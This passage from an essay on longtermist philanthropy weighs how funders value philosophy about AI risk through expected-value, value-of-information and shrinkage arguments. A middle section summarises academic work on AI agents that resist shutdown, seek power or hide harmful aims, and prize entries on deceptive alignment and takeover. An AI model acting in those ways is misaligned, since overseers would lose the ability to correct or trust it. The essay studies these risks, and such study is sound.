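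4. The expected value of an action is therefore roughly the probability of an OK outcome × a fixed large number, and the best action is the one that raises the probability most.

A funder comparing grants to reduce AI risk doesn't need to know how good the future would be, because that value is the same for every grant. If one project would lower the risk by two millionths and another, at the same price, by one millionth, the first is twice as good whatever the future is worth.

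The third step carries the most weight. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, call the assumption Dichotomy and reject it. Their test case, in the edition on Forethought's newsletter, is a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to nothing but would also lock in authoritarian control, lowering the value of all future civilisation by 5%. Bostrom's rule favours the government, since 100% is a better chance of survival than 99%. Expected value favours the status quo:

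status quo: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99
world government: 1.00 × 0.95 = 0.95

The government would be the better choice only if the risk it removed were above 5%. Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, so the example does not refute him. But it shows that the rule is a shortcut for expected value, and that it fails when the quality of the surviving future is also at stake. William MacAskill, one of the two critics, had helped make the best-known case for putting the far future first.

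### The case for strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) consider the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society should spend its money or which career a person should choose. They argue that in those decisions, every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good then than in the near future. They define the far future as beginning at some surprisingly distant date, such as 100 years from now.

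In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill first estimate an upper limit on how much good money can do in the near term. Insecticide-treated nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They doubt that any well-evidenced programme does much better, though they allow that a more speculative one might. They leave out animals to avoid comparing species.

Greaves and MacAskill next estimate the expected number of future people, which a small chance of a very large future can dominate. If 10 billion people lived in each century for a million years, there would be 10^14 (a hundred trillion) future lives. Adding a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years raises the expected number a hundredfold. A 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10^32. They use 10^24 as their main estimate, and also run the argument with 10^18 and with the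 Earthbound 10^14 for readers who distrust the space scenarios.

None of this matters if the effects of present actions fade. But some effects may last, because the world can enter persistent states, which are conditions that last a very long time once entered. Extinction is the plainest example, since humanity would not evolve again, and humanity's survival is another. A world under the permanent control of an AI system, or of a dictator who hands power to one, might be a third. If we can now change the chance of ending up in one such state rather than another, the effect does not fade.

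The argument also requires that someone can change those chances. The most solid example in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" is the search for large asteroids. By 2012, NASA had spent $71 million on the search and had tracked more than 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across. The paper concludes that the best far-future options beat bed nets by a wide margin, and that strong longtermism follows.

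Their calculation equates the value of an option with its expected value and assumes that value is total welfare, though they argue that the conclusion holds under several changes to these assumptions. They concede that it may depend on one controversial assumption, the weight given to very small probabilities. Later work on the value of the philosophy has to address the objections to that assumption. Thornley's *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, separates the paper's claim about the value of our actions from its further claim about what we ought to do. A funder can use the first claim and leave the second to philosophers.

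Greaves and MacAskill also point out that a society unsure how to help the far future could fund research on the question, or save its money until a good opportunity comes. They need this point to answer people who think that nothing can be done. As a result, an argument for longtermism is also an argument for funding research on priorities, which is their own field.

### From these inputs to a ranking

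A funder can rank causes by comparing *f × p × V*, the risk removed times the value at stake, for the same sum spent on each. Greaves and MacAskill do this for AI in a few lines. They put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century at 0.1%, well below the 1–10% that experts tended to give. They suppose that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. Then:

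0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or one chance in 100,000, for $1 billion
one chance in 100,000 ÷ 10 million = one in a trillion, for each $100
one in a trillion × 10^14 future lives = 100 lives, for each $100

The same method gives figures for other causes. The pandemic figure is based on a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction within a century and the assumption that spending $250 billion on health systems would remove 1% of that risk. The asteroid figure covers the cost of finding the remaining objects more than 10 kilometres across.

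| Lives, or their equivalent, per $100 | Future of 10^24 lives | Future of 10^18 lives | Future of 10^14 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Malaria nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

AI ranks first in every column, and pandemics always rank above asteroids. Malaria nets rank last in the first two columns and second in the last. The size of the future multiplies the three extinction-type risks equally, so it can change how nets rank against them but not their order relative to each other. Disagreement about how much future people matter therefore affects the choice between malaria nets and existential risk, but not the choice between AI and pandemics.

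AI's lead over pandemics comes from the first two inputs. The authors compare carefully targeted spending on AI with a very broad programme of strengthening health systems, which they put at the top of the range of likely costs and say was not designed to prevent extinction. Targeted work on engineered viruses might close much of the roughly 5,000-fold gap, so the order of these rows is weak evidence about which cause a funder should prefer.

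The comparison with bed nets is more robust, because even with the smallest future, the AI estimate could be 4,000 times too high before nets matched it. Replacing the cautious 0.1% risk with Carlsmith's 5% would raise the AI estimate another 50 times. But *The Case for Strong Longtermism* says that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much AI safety work achieves per dollar. Its figure of 1% for $1 billion is a judgement, not backed by anything comparable to the malaria trials. If the right figure were zero, or if the money did harm, AI safety would rank below nets however large the future.

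The figures also depend on how much funding AI safety received when the paper was written. The paper notes that Open Philanthropy, then the only major foundation with a key focus on AI, was spending less than $30 million a year on it, and leaves open whether its thesis would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the far future. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) makes the related point that the standard case covers a small set of risks and choices, at the present margin. Philanthropy for AI safety is now many times larger, so an extra $100 should buy less than it did.

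Most of the inputs in this table come from astronomers, public health researchers, the World Bank and surveys of AI researchers. Philosophers supplied the number of future lives worth counting, the reason for counting them, and the rule for multiplying. These separate a longtermist funder from GiveWell, and one good paper can supply them for many years of grantmaking.

### How an AI would choose

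Philosophers also apply the same theory of rational choice to the AI system itself, asking what an artificial agent with goals of its own would do. J. Dmitri Gallow, in "Instrumental Divergence", asks whether agents with randomly chosen desires would tend towards the same dangerous means. Adam Bales asks whether a capable AI would avoid exploitation, and so behave as if it maximised expected utility. Elliott Thornley studies agents that we can switch off, and Christian Tarsney asks whether artificial agents would seek power by default.

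Bales doubts that an old argument shows that any sufficiently advanced AI will satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, as some writers infer. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples. A trader who gives it an apple can sell it a plum, then a pear, then the apple again, for a penny each time, and repeat the cycle until the agent has no pennies left. Agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms can't be exploited this way. If Bales is right that the inference fails, much of the theory about what superintelligent agents will do describes a kind of agent that nobody may ever build.

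Thorstad's paper challenges an argument for AI risk, that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for most goals, but denies that agents will therefore pursue it whatever the consequences. Money would help him achieve many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Anyone forecasting catastrophe from AI has to show that AI systems would want power enough to disempower humanity to get it.

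The most ambitious attempt to prove something of the kind is a set of theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, an agent will spend eternity in one of three states: switched off, or in one of two rooms behind a door. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to these states, and in four of them the best state is behind the door. Counted this way, most goals lead the agent to avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues conjecture that similar reasoning would lead capable agents to accumulate resources at others' expense.

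Thorstad replies by replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland has ten of the twelve states, an agent's favorite state is there in ten out of every twelve possible preference orderings, so by the same count most agents would choose to enter it. Either this is an easy remedy for the danger, or a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do. Thorstad adds, citing Gallow, that an agent that wants to keep its options open might have reason to spare humanity, since a world without people has fewer agents to deal with.

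Thorstad also tests the older, informal argument that people will cause catastrophe by training systems on badly specified goals. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone alive tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that models like GPT-4o understand what people want, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable model would do, especially because, as Thorstad acknowledges, a system that aimed to harm people would have reason to hide it.

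A funder looking for a probability will find this paper hard to use. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments do not establish a thesis about power-seeking, but Carlsmith never claimed that they did. He gave Alignment difficulty a probability of 40%, and a claim can be 40% likely without being established. A reader persuaded by Thorstad might halve the figures for Alignment difficulty and Power-seeking, which would cut Carlsmith's total to 1.3%. Another, equally persuaded, might decide that Carlsmith had already allowed for such doubts and keep his figures. The paper does not settle which reader is right, so whoever sets the funder's strategy would have to decide.

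Thornley's work is useful in a different way, as a contribution to engineering. In "The Shutdown Problem" he proves that agents meeting a few innocent-looking conditions will often try to interfere with their own off switch, either to stop people from pressing it or to make them press it. He suggests building agents that have no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time. If this works, it lowers the risk, and a funder could support it on the same grounds as a laboratory's safety research. It does not help the funder decide whether AI deserves more money than pandemics, or estimate how much good Thornley's own project is likely to do.

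This leaves a gap in the argument about funders. The argument's fourth premise is that funders pay for work that supplies the inputs they need, but philosophy about how machines choose seldom supplies one. A funder that pays for this philosophy is paying for a possible reduction in risk, which a demand for numbers doesn't explain. The gap is easy to miss because both kinds of work use the same mathematics and often come from the same people. Thornley, for example, wrote the guide to strong longtermism, and Tarsney wrote with Greaves on its scope.

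### What other traditions supply

Critical and continental philosophers do not publish figures like Carlsmith's, and to that extent premise 3 is safe. But his figures involve subjects that other scholars know more about. His 40% for Disempowerment depends partly on whether societies rein in a dangerous technology after it has done damage. As evidence that they do, he cites the retreat from nuclear power after several accidents, the spread of nuclear weapons, which was slower than he would have predicted in 1950, and the refusal to clone human beings. As evidence that they may not, he cites climate change, where clear warnings have not been enough. He describes this reading of history as his impression. A historian who showed that the restraint came from luck or cost could change the figure as much as any theorist could, and raising it from 40% to 60% would raise the whole estimate by half.

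Political philosophers have also begun to work on the far future. Schmidt and Barrett's *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2023) suggests that the case for longtermism may be more robust when applied to the design of institutions than to individual choices. Their chapter appears in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), whose contributors include lawyers, psychologists and political scientists, and both critics and supporters of longtermism. Philosophers can consider whether a parliament should represent future generations, for example, without first estimating how many there will be.

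Decision-theoretic philosophy has even less of a monopoly on decision rules. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who studied under Martin Heidegger, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that where technology might end human life, people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one, and that nobody may gamble with humanity's whole existence. His rule comes from the continental tradition, addresses the danger that worries the funders, and requires no probability estimate. Contractualism can go further and rank grants, as Rethink Priorities found. Carlsmith himself sometimes reasons this way. He holds that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living human. That is a claim about who has the right to decide, and it would stand if the risk were half what he thinks.

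Jonas's rule would help a funder that was considering a campaign to forbid the building of superintelligence, but not one choosing between two laboratories that both hoped to make the technology safer, because it rules out the gamble regardless of how much either would improve the odds. A funder with hundreds of applications faces the choice between laboratories far more often. To make it, the funder needs to know what share of the risk each project would remove, which Carlsmith left aside and Greaves and MacAskill had to guess.

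## Whether an expected-value rule favours philosophy that is easy to estimate

Decision theorists have a method that a funder can use to estimate what a philosophy paper would be worth before anyone has written it. A small example shows that a new idea can be worth more by this method than a probability or a ranking, which should not happen if premises 2 and 4 held without qualification. Work that is easy to estimate gains its advantage later, when a careful funder decides how far to trust the estimate.

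### What research is worth to someone with a choice to make

The value of information is the improvement a person can expect from making a decision after seeing a piece of research instead of before it:

value of information = Σ P(*r*) × EV(best option, given *r*) − EV(best option now)

The sum runs over every possible research result *r*, and EV stands for expected value. Someone who chooses now has to pick one option for all circumstances, while someone who waits can pick a different option for each result, or ignore the result if it doesn't help. Free research therefore never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it only if some possible result would change the choice.

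The mathematician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967, in answer to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds closely related arguments in a 1931 paper by the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson and in an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Good credited an earlier treatment by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. The engineer Ronald Howard helped make the idea a practical tool in the 1960s.

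Good's proof is about experiments, which philosophers seldom run, but Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* extends it to changes of mind that come from thinking alone. The extension requires the person to regard the coming change as learning, which implies that the probabilities they might end up with average out to the one they hold now. A funder who is sure that a commissioned report will raise its estimate of AI risk fails this condition, and should raise the estimate now instead of paying for the report.

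### Two grants and a new idea

Suppose a funder is choosing between two grants of equal size. Grant A pays for AI safety work that yields 100 units of good if AI risk is high and 10 if it is not. Grant B pays for vaccinations that yield 50 units either way. The funder thinks there is a 0.4 probability that the risk is high.

Grant A: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46
Grant B: 50

The funder chooses B. For any probability *p*, A is worth 10 + 90*p*, so A is the better choice only if *p* is above 40 ÷ 90, or about 0.444. Before paying, the funder could buy one of several pieces of research.

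| Research | What the funder then does | Expected value of the decision | Value of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Funds B | 50 | |
| A report that will move the probability to 0.6 or 0.2, with equal chance | Funds A (worth 64) at 0.6, and B at 0.2 | 0.5 × 64 + 0.5 × 50 = 57 | 7 |
| A report that will move it to 0.43 or 0.37, with equal chance | Funds B in both cases | 50 | 0 |
| Conceptual work with a 0.3 chance of revealing a new grant, C, worth 80 | Funds C if the work reveals it, and otherwise B | 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50 = 59 | 9 |
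| Certain knowledge of whether the risk is high | Funds A if it is, and otherwise B | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 | 20 |

The report that can never move the probability past 0.444 is worth nothing to this funder, though it may be the better piece of philosophy. The conceptual work gives no probability of catastrophe, yet it has a higher expected value than the report that moves the probability to 0.6 or 0.2. Different inputs would reverse this order. If the chance of finding C were 0.2 instead of 0.3, for example, the conceptual work would be worth 6.

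A funder can also estimate the value of an essay that contains no numbers. Suppose it values a public campaign about extinction at 60 units and its best alternative at 50, and sees a one in ten chance that an essay by a critic like O'Sullivan will convince it that the campaign achieves nothing. If convinced, the funder would switch and gain 50 units, so considering the essay is worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 units. The funder can supply these figures itself, and they need only be accurate enough for it to see that the essay might change its mind.

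Funding both the useful report and the conceptual work is worth less than the sum of their separate values. If the conceptual work reveals C, the report has no value, because C at 80 units beats A even when the probability is 0.6. The two together are therefore worth 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 57 − 50 = 13.9 units, not 16. Research also costs money that could do good elsewhere. If each project cost a tenth as much as a grant, spending that money on vaccinations would yield about 5 units, so the net gain would be 2 units for the report and 4 for the conceptual work.

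An estimate of *p*, the probability of catastrophe, also has fewer uses than its prominence suggests. The benefit of an AI grant is *f × p × V*, so *p* usually cancels when a funder compares two AI grants. For a fund that may spend only on AI, a report on *p* is therefore worth little unless it affects whether to save the money or the grants address different steps towards catastrophe. Such a fund would gain more from research on *f*, the share of the risk that a project removes, and the best person to improve that estimate may be an engineer or a historian of arms control. A funder that divides its money between AI and other causes has much more use for *p*. It can also use the same report for years, and if ten pairs of grants like A and B depended on it, the report would be worth 70 units instead of 7.

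### How far to trust the price

The 0.3 chance that the conceptual work reveals a grant and the grant's value of 80 are both guesses. Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell before Open Philanthropy, argued in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011) that funders should not act on such guesses without adjusting them. He was criticising people who multiply rough figures together, admit that the result is very uncertain, and use it anyway because it seems as likely to be too low as too high. In his example, a person can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but also makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Anyone who took both estimates literally would leave the child and fund the research.

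His remedy is shrinkage, which means moving an estimate towards what one expected beforehand, and moving it further the noisier it is. He borrowed an example from a beer-ranking website, which treated every beer as though it already had ten reviews at the site's average of 3.66 out of 5. By that formula, a beer with one five-star review scores about 3.78, and a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.88.

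For grants, the formula uses the prior, which is the funder's view of such projects before it has studied this one:

adjusted estimate = prior mean + *w* × (estimate − prior mean)

*w* = (prior spread)² ÷ ((prior spread)² + (error spread)²)

The prior mean is the value the funder would expect from a typical project of the kind. The prior spread is the standard deviation of the projects' true values around that mean, and the error spread is the standard deviation of the errors in estimates like this one. Suppose the prior mean and prior spread are both 10, and an analyst estimates that a project is worth 50. If the error spread is 10, *w* is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5 and the adjusted estimate is 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30. If the error spread is 30, *w* is 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1 and the adjusted estimate is 14. With errors that large, the analyst would have to estimate 210 for the adjusted estimate to reach 30.

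The same formula can reverse the ranking of the two pieces of philosophy. Suppose the funder expects a typical philosophy grant to be worth 2 units, with a prior spread of 3. It knows roughly what the report might conclude and which decision it would inform, so it gives its estimate of 7 for the report an error spread of 3. The estimate of 9 for the conceptual work rests on two guesses, so the funder gives it an error spread of 9.

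Report: 2 + 0.5 × (7 − 2) = 4.5
Conceptual work: 2 + 0.1 × (9 − 2) = 2.7

The report now ranks higher, although the funder's aim and decision rule have not changed. On these assumptions the reversal is also correct, because the less reliable estimate is weaker evidence. A preference like the one in the argument's conclusion can therefore be defended on expected-value grounds, since a careful maximiser discounts benefits it cannot estimate well, and the benefits of conceptual work are often hard to estimate.

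The discount depends on how well the funder can estimate what the grant would do, not on whether the philosopher uses probabilities. A theorem about the preferences of artificial agents may be exact and still leave everyone unable to guess which grant it would change. A historian's study of why nations held back from nuclear weapons may contain no formula, but a funder that accepts Carlsmith's framework can see which of its figures the study bears on and how far the total might move. If ease of estimation were all that mattered, the historian's study would often be the safer grant.

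The formula also gives a reason to consult people who think differently. Karnofsky put more weight on a conclusion when several lines of analysis supported it, "as unrelated to one another as possible". The project with an estimate of 50 and an error spread of 30 had an adjusted estimate of 14. If two analysts whose mistakes are independent both estimate 50, the error spread of their average falls to about 21 and the adjusted estimate rises to about 17. With four such analysts, it rises to about 22. But if all four share the same training and make the same mistakes, the adjusted estimate stays at 14, however confident they are. Shah's rough agreement with Carlsmith about AI risk therefore adds little, and a critic from another tradition who reached a similar conclusion would add more.

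Someone still has to choose the prior, and the choice can decide the result. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, David Barry started from an estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100, and assumed that this was in the best 5% of what such charities achieve. If the middle 95% of the charities spanned a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, the typical one would save a life for about $4,500. If they spanned a factor of only ten, the figure would be about $260. Karnofsky accepted that he could not formally justify a prior for charities, since nobody knows whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all giving. Choosing a prior for a philosophy grant raises the same difficulty.

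### The optimiser's curse

Suppose three projects are all worth nothing, and a funder estimates the value of each with a random error whose standard deviation is one unit. The estimates average zero, but the highest of the three averages about 0.85. A funder that picks the highest will be disappointed on average, even though each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it affects any attempt to rank options by imperfect estimates. The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values lie further apart. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated figures in 2007, but this pattern held.

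The optimiser's curse does more damage when some estimates are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 30 charitable projects whose true effects all came from one distribution, with a mean of zero and a spread of 100 lives per million dollars. Half were well-evidenced projects with an error spread of 50, and half were speculative ones with an error spread of 200. A funder who picked the highest estimate chose a speculative project 93% of the time, and usually chose wrongly. Ignoring the speculative half saved nearly twice as many lives on average. After shrinkage, which multiplies the well-evidenced estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, the funder picked a well-evidenced project about 90% of the time and made the right choice between the two kinds in about 75% of cases. Because titotal assumed that speculative projects are no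 better on average, the simulation is not evidence on whether AI safety is better than malaria nets.

People at the funders have long known about the problem. Muehlhauser argued in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* in 2011, some years before he wrote about Open Philanthropy's governance grants, that options should be ranked by the adjusted estimates, never by the raw ones. Making the adjustment is harder, because nobody observes the true effects, so nobody can measure how widely they vary or how large the errors are. A funder that guesses these numbers badly adds a new source of error.

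Working without numbers does not avoid the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that a donor who compares groups by how good they feel about each one is still ranking them on uncertain judgements. A grantmaker who funds the most impressive applicants will tend to pick people whose promise they have overestimated, often most of all the people they know least about. Those people probably include an unusual philosopher from an unfamiliar department and, in many cases, a 23-year-old who wants to work on AI safety.

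The discount cannot apply only to philosophy. In the forum discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, one commenter worried that people are much more uncertain about the value of AI safety research than about the short-term benefits of giving poor people cash. In *Error-Adjusted Expected Value* (2011), Chappell had similarly doubted that a rough subjective probability of doom from some future technology should count the same as a well-established probability of an asteroid strike. The same doubt applies to Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for AI safety spending.

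Karnofsky's formula heavily discounts such claims. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an action is claimed to be worth *X*, with an error whose standard deviation is also *X*. The adjusted value is *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the more extravagant the claim, the less it counts. Karnofsky used this to answer Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people unless you hand over a few dollars. A funder that discounted longtermist estimates in the same way would find it hard to fund AI safety on the basis of them.

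The philosopher Toby Ord objected that the result depends on the shape of the prior. Karnofsky used a normal distribution (the bell curve), in which values far from the mean are almost impossible. Ord agreed that people should adjust their estimates but denied that a normal or log-normal distribution was right for cases like the mugger's. If a few actions matter millions of times more than most, a very large claim deserves more credit than the formula allows. The disagreement is about how much good different actions do and how often, which is partly a philosophical question, and the answer matters more to the case for AI philanthropy than to the case for malaria nets.

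A funder may side with Ord, but it should then be equally reluctant to shrink its estimates for conceptual philosophy, where a few ideas may also matter vastly more than the rest. If it shrank those estimates heavily and its estimates for AI safety grants hardly at all, it would no longer be following an expected-value rule, and its preference for the safety grants would need some other explanation.

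### Paying for ideas nobody has had

Conceptual philosophers' best reply to shrinkage is hits-based giving. Because Coefficient Giving will accept a 10% chance of a 30,000-fold return, nobody has to promise that a given essay will be useful. Shrinkage still allows such bets, because *w* depends on the error spread relative to the prior spread. If the true values of philosophical projects had a spread of 30 instead of 10, an estimate of 50 with an error spread of 30 would shrink only to 30. The spread may well be wide. For example, Bostrom's 2002 essay contained no calculations, but funders still sort dangers by the category it introduced.

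It is less clear whether anyone can predict such successes. The statistician Andrew Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that, a year after Smith and Winkler's paper, he and his colleagues published one that overlapped with it a good deal. His has been cited three times in about twenty years. He considers Smith and Winkler's the better paper and partly blames his own dull title, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees". A funder reading the two proposals in 2005 would have struggled to assign them very different probabilities of success.

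The exact probability matters, because a grant that would return 30,000-fold if it succeeded clears a bar of 2,000 only if its chance of success is above about 6.7%. A funder would struggle to tell from its results whether that chance was 10% or 5%. A hundred grants would produce about ten successes at the higher rate and five at the lower, and luck could easily hide the difference. Few funders have made a hundred comparable grants in conceptual philosophy.

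The size of the return is harder still to estimate. Staff could list the steps by which the lead-paint scanner would do good, but nobody can do that for a grant not yet thought of. Good's proof does not help either, because, as Skyrms notes, it assumes equivalent options before and after the experiment. In the worked case, the funder could estimate the value of the conceptual work only because the example supplied the 0.3 and the 80 in advance. A graduate student in operations research, commenting on *Value of Information*, made the same complaint about applying the method to careers, where listing the options is probably harder than choosing among them.

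Economists have studied the related case of people who are unaware of some states of the world. Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, shows that for a given decision-maker these two values trade off against each other. For example, a grower who has never thought of drought may farm where wet and dry years are equally likely. Planting only for rain yields 2 units in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, an average of 1. A grower who knew about drought and had a perfect forecast would average 2, so awareness and information together are worth 1 unit. If some mixture of crops yields nearly 2 units in either kind of year, hearing about drought is worth almost the whole unit and a forecast almost nothing. If crops planted for drought yield nothing in a wet year, hearing about drought is worth nothing without the forecast.

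A similar trade-off could arise with AI. Carlsmith's report leaves out the misuse of obedient AI systems. If some precautions work against both misuse and rebellious AI, a philosopher can do most of the good by drawing a funder's attention to misuse, and estimating a precise probability for each danger adds little. The probabilities matter more if money spent on one danger does nothing about the other. Awareness also has risks. Galanis (2015) finds in *The value of information under unawareness* that information can make decisions worse for people who are unaware of some possibilities, because they misread what their changing awareness reveals.

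Quiggin can calculate the value of hearing about drought because he knows about drought, but the grower does not and so cannot. A funder likewise cannot estimate the value of an idea it has not had. At best, it can ask how often earlier work of the same kind led to something worth funding, and shrink that estimate heavily if there are few cases.

### A standard and a procedure

Ord also complained that Karnofsky's post did not distinguish the aim of choosing the option with the highest expected value from the way of calculating that value. He thought the aim was fairly uncontroversial for decisions of this kind, as long as people calculate correctly. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post and now runs the AI company Anthropic, replied that the practical question was as important as the philosophical one. He accepted expected value as a goal but thought it was often a poor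 "operating framework", meaning a practice of explicitly writing down probabilities and payoffs.

Expected value can be a standard for judging which choices are good, given what the chooser could know, or a procedure for making choices by estimating probabilities and payoffs and multiplying them. Someone can accept the standard and reject the procedure, much as a batter can aim to hit the ball without solving equations for its flight. Amodei compared explicit calculation to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth, which is valid in principle but useless in practice. He asked what the expected value of promoting the rule of law in a country would be, and thought that rough ideas such as "good incentives" would serve better than trying to add up the results.

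Premise 2, that a funder needs probabilities, a decision rule and a common ranking, follows from the procedure but not from the standard, which requires only good choices, however the funder reaches them. Coefficient Giving, which calls its quantitative frameworks "only tools", is closer to the standard than to the procedure. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, also from 2011, likewise treats cost-effectiveness as the aim but doubts that formal estimates are the best way to reach it.

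Another commenter on Karnofsky's post, Jonah S, argued that donors should calculate. The values of charitable projects may differ by many powers of ten, and people can barely distinguish a thousandfold gain from a millionfold one by intuition, so a donor who relies on intuition alone may miss the best projects. He thought it implausible that unaided intuition could do better at reducing existential risk than intuition combined with careful calculation. This is a strong reason to calculate when choosing between causes, where even a crude estimate can reveal a gap of several thousandfold. It is a weaker reason when choosing between two philosophers, because no estimate of what their work would achieve is accurate enough to detect such a gap.

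Karnofsky preferred to present intuitions openly as intuitions and let discussion correct them. He admitted that people may trust their gut only because it favours what they would like to be true, and that outsiders can check a formula more easily. The difficulty of checking intuitions is a serious problem for a funder accused of liking only its own kind of philosophy. A grantmaker who turns down a conceptual project because its benefits seem too speculative has applied shrinkage, whether or not they use the word. If they don't state the weight they used, nobody else can tell whether they applied the same one to a fellowship in AI safety.

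## What these funders have paid philosophers to do

Funders seldom publish the weights behind their decisions, but they do publish their grants and prizes, along with some of their reasons. If the argument's conclusion is right, that record should show that they paid for philosophy that supplies probabilities, decision rules and rankings much more often than for other kinds. Two contests fit this closely, but the grants to institutes and individual philosophers fit it less well.

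### Prizes for changing a probability

In September 2022 the Future Fund, which made longtermist grants for FTX's foundation, offered to pay anyone who could change its mind about AI. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, wrote that better answers to questions about AI could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. They listed three propositions, the probability they gave each one, and the revised probabilities at which they would pay a prize.

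| Proposition | Starting probability | Probability that would earn a prize |
|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential | 15% | 7% or 35% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% |

The fund used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean, roughly, AI that can do, for $25 an hour or less, any job a person can do, or AI that transforms the world as much as that would. It offered $500,000 for published analysis that moved one of its probabilities to a threshold, and $1.5 million for moving either of the first two below 3% or above 75%. It also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions, or a new standard critique of the fund's position, even if its probabilities stayed the same.

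The figures were Nick Beckstead's own, and he described them as betting odds he would consider fair. His 15% drew heavily on Carlsmith's report, whose estimates he found reasonable though perhaps somewhat low overall. He wrote that he would probably change his mind if somebody convinced him that Carlsmith's premises deserved much higher or lower probabilities.

The fund paid only for large changes to its figures because these would have clearer consequences for its work. An excellent essay that raised the first figure from 15% to 20% would not have won any of the half-million-dollar prizes. The same reasoning underlies the value of information.

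In the announcement, the fund also said it liked deductively valid arguments with carefully examined premises, or "analytic philosopher style", and gave Carlsmith's report as the example. It liked authors to state their probabilities, and said that a group of technical experts who disagreed with it would be more persuasive if they seemed comfortable with subjective probability. These were suggestions, not conditions of entry, but they are the plainest statement of this preference by any of these funders. To guard against biased judging, the fund asked a forecasting company, Good Judgment, to select a panel of "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, who could recommend prizes that the fund had missed.

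The choice of questions mattered as much as the style. The fund named two great dangers from advanced AI: loss of control, and the concentration of power in the hands of whoever has the best systems. None of the three propositions covers the second. A political philosopher who showed that AI would probably entrench a tyranny could still have won one of the smaller prizes, of $15,000 or $50,000, for work that informed the fund's overall perspective. A preference for numbers doesn't explain this gap, since the fund could also have estimated the probability of tyranny.

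FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note that payment now seemed very unlikely, so nobody learned whether a philosopher could have changed the figures.

### What the second contest changed

Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor, with $225,000 for six essays. Entrants could address the probability that AGI would arrive by 1 January 2043, or the probability that loss of control would cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges' answers ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. They gave 67% of the marks for considerations that changed a judge's beliefs and 33% for clarifying the underlying concepts. An essay could therefore earn credit for clarifying relevant concepts even if it didn't change any judge's probabilities.

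Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two $50,000 first prizes for arguing that financial markets are not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other for arguing that human evolution provides no evidence that the abilities of AI systems will suddenly outgrow the methods used to keep them safe.

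David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff each received $37,500. Wheaton put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later, below 1% by default. Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of an AI takeover from classes of comparable events. Michael Cohen and Alex Bates each won a third prize of $25,000, Cohen for arguing that systems trained to imitate people are probably safe, and Bates for a method of combining uncertain forecasts.

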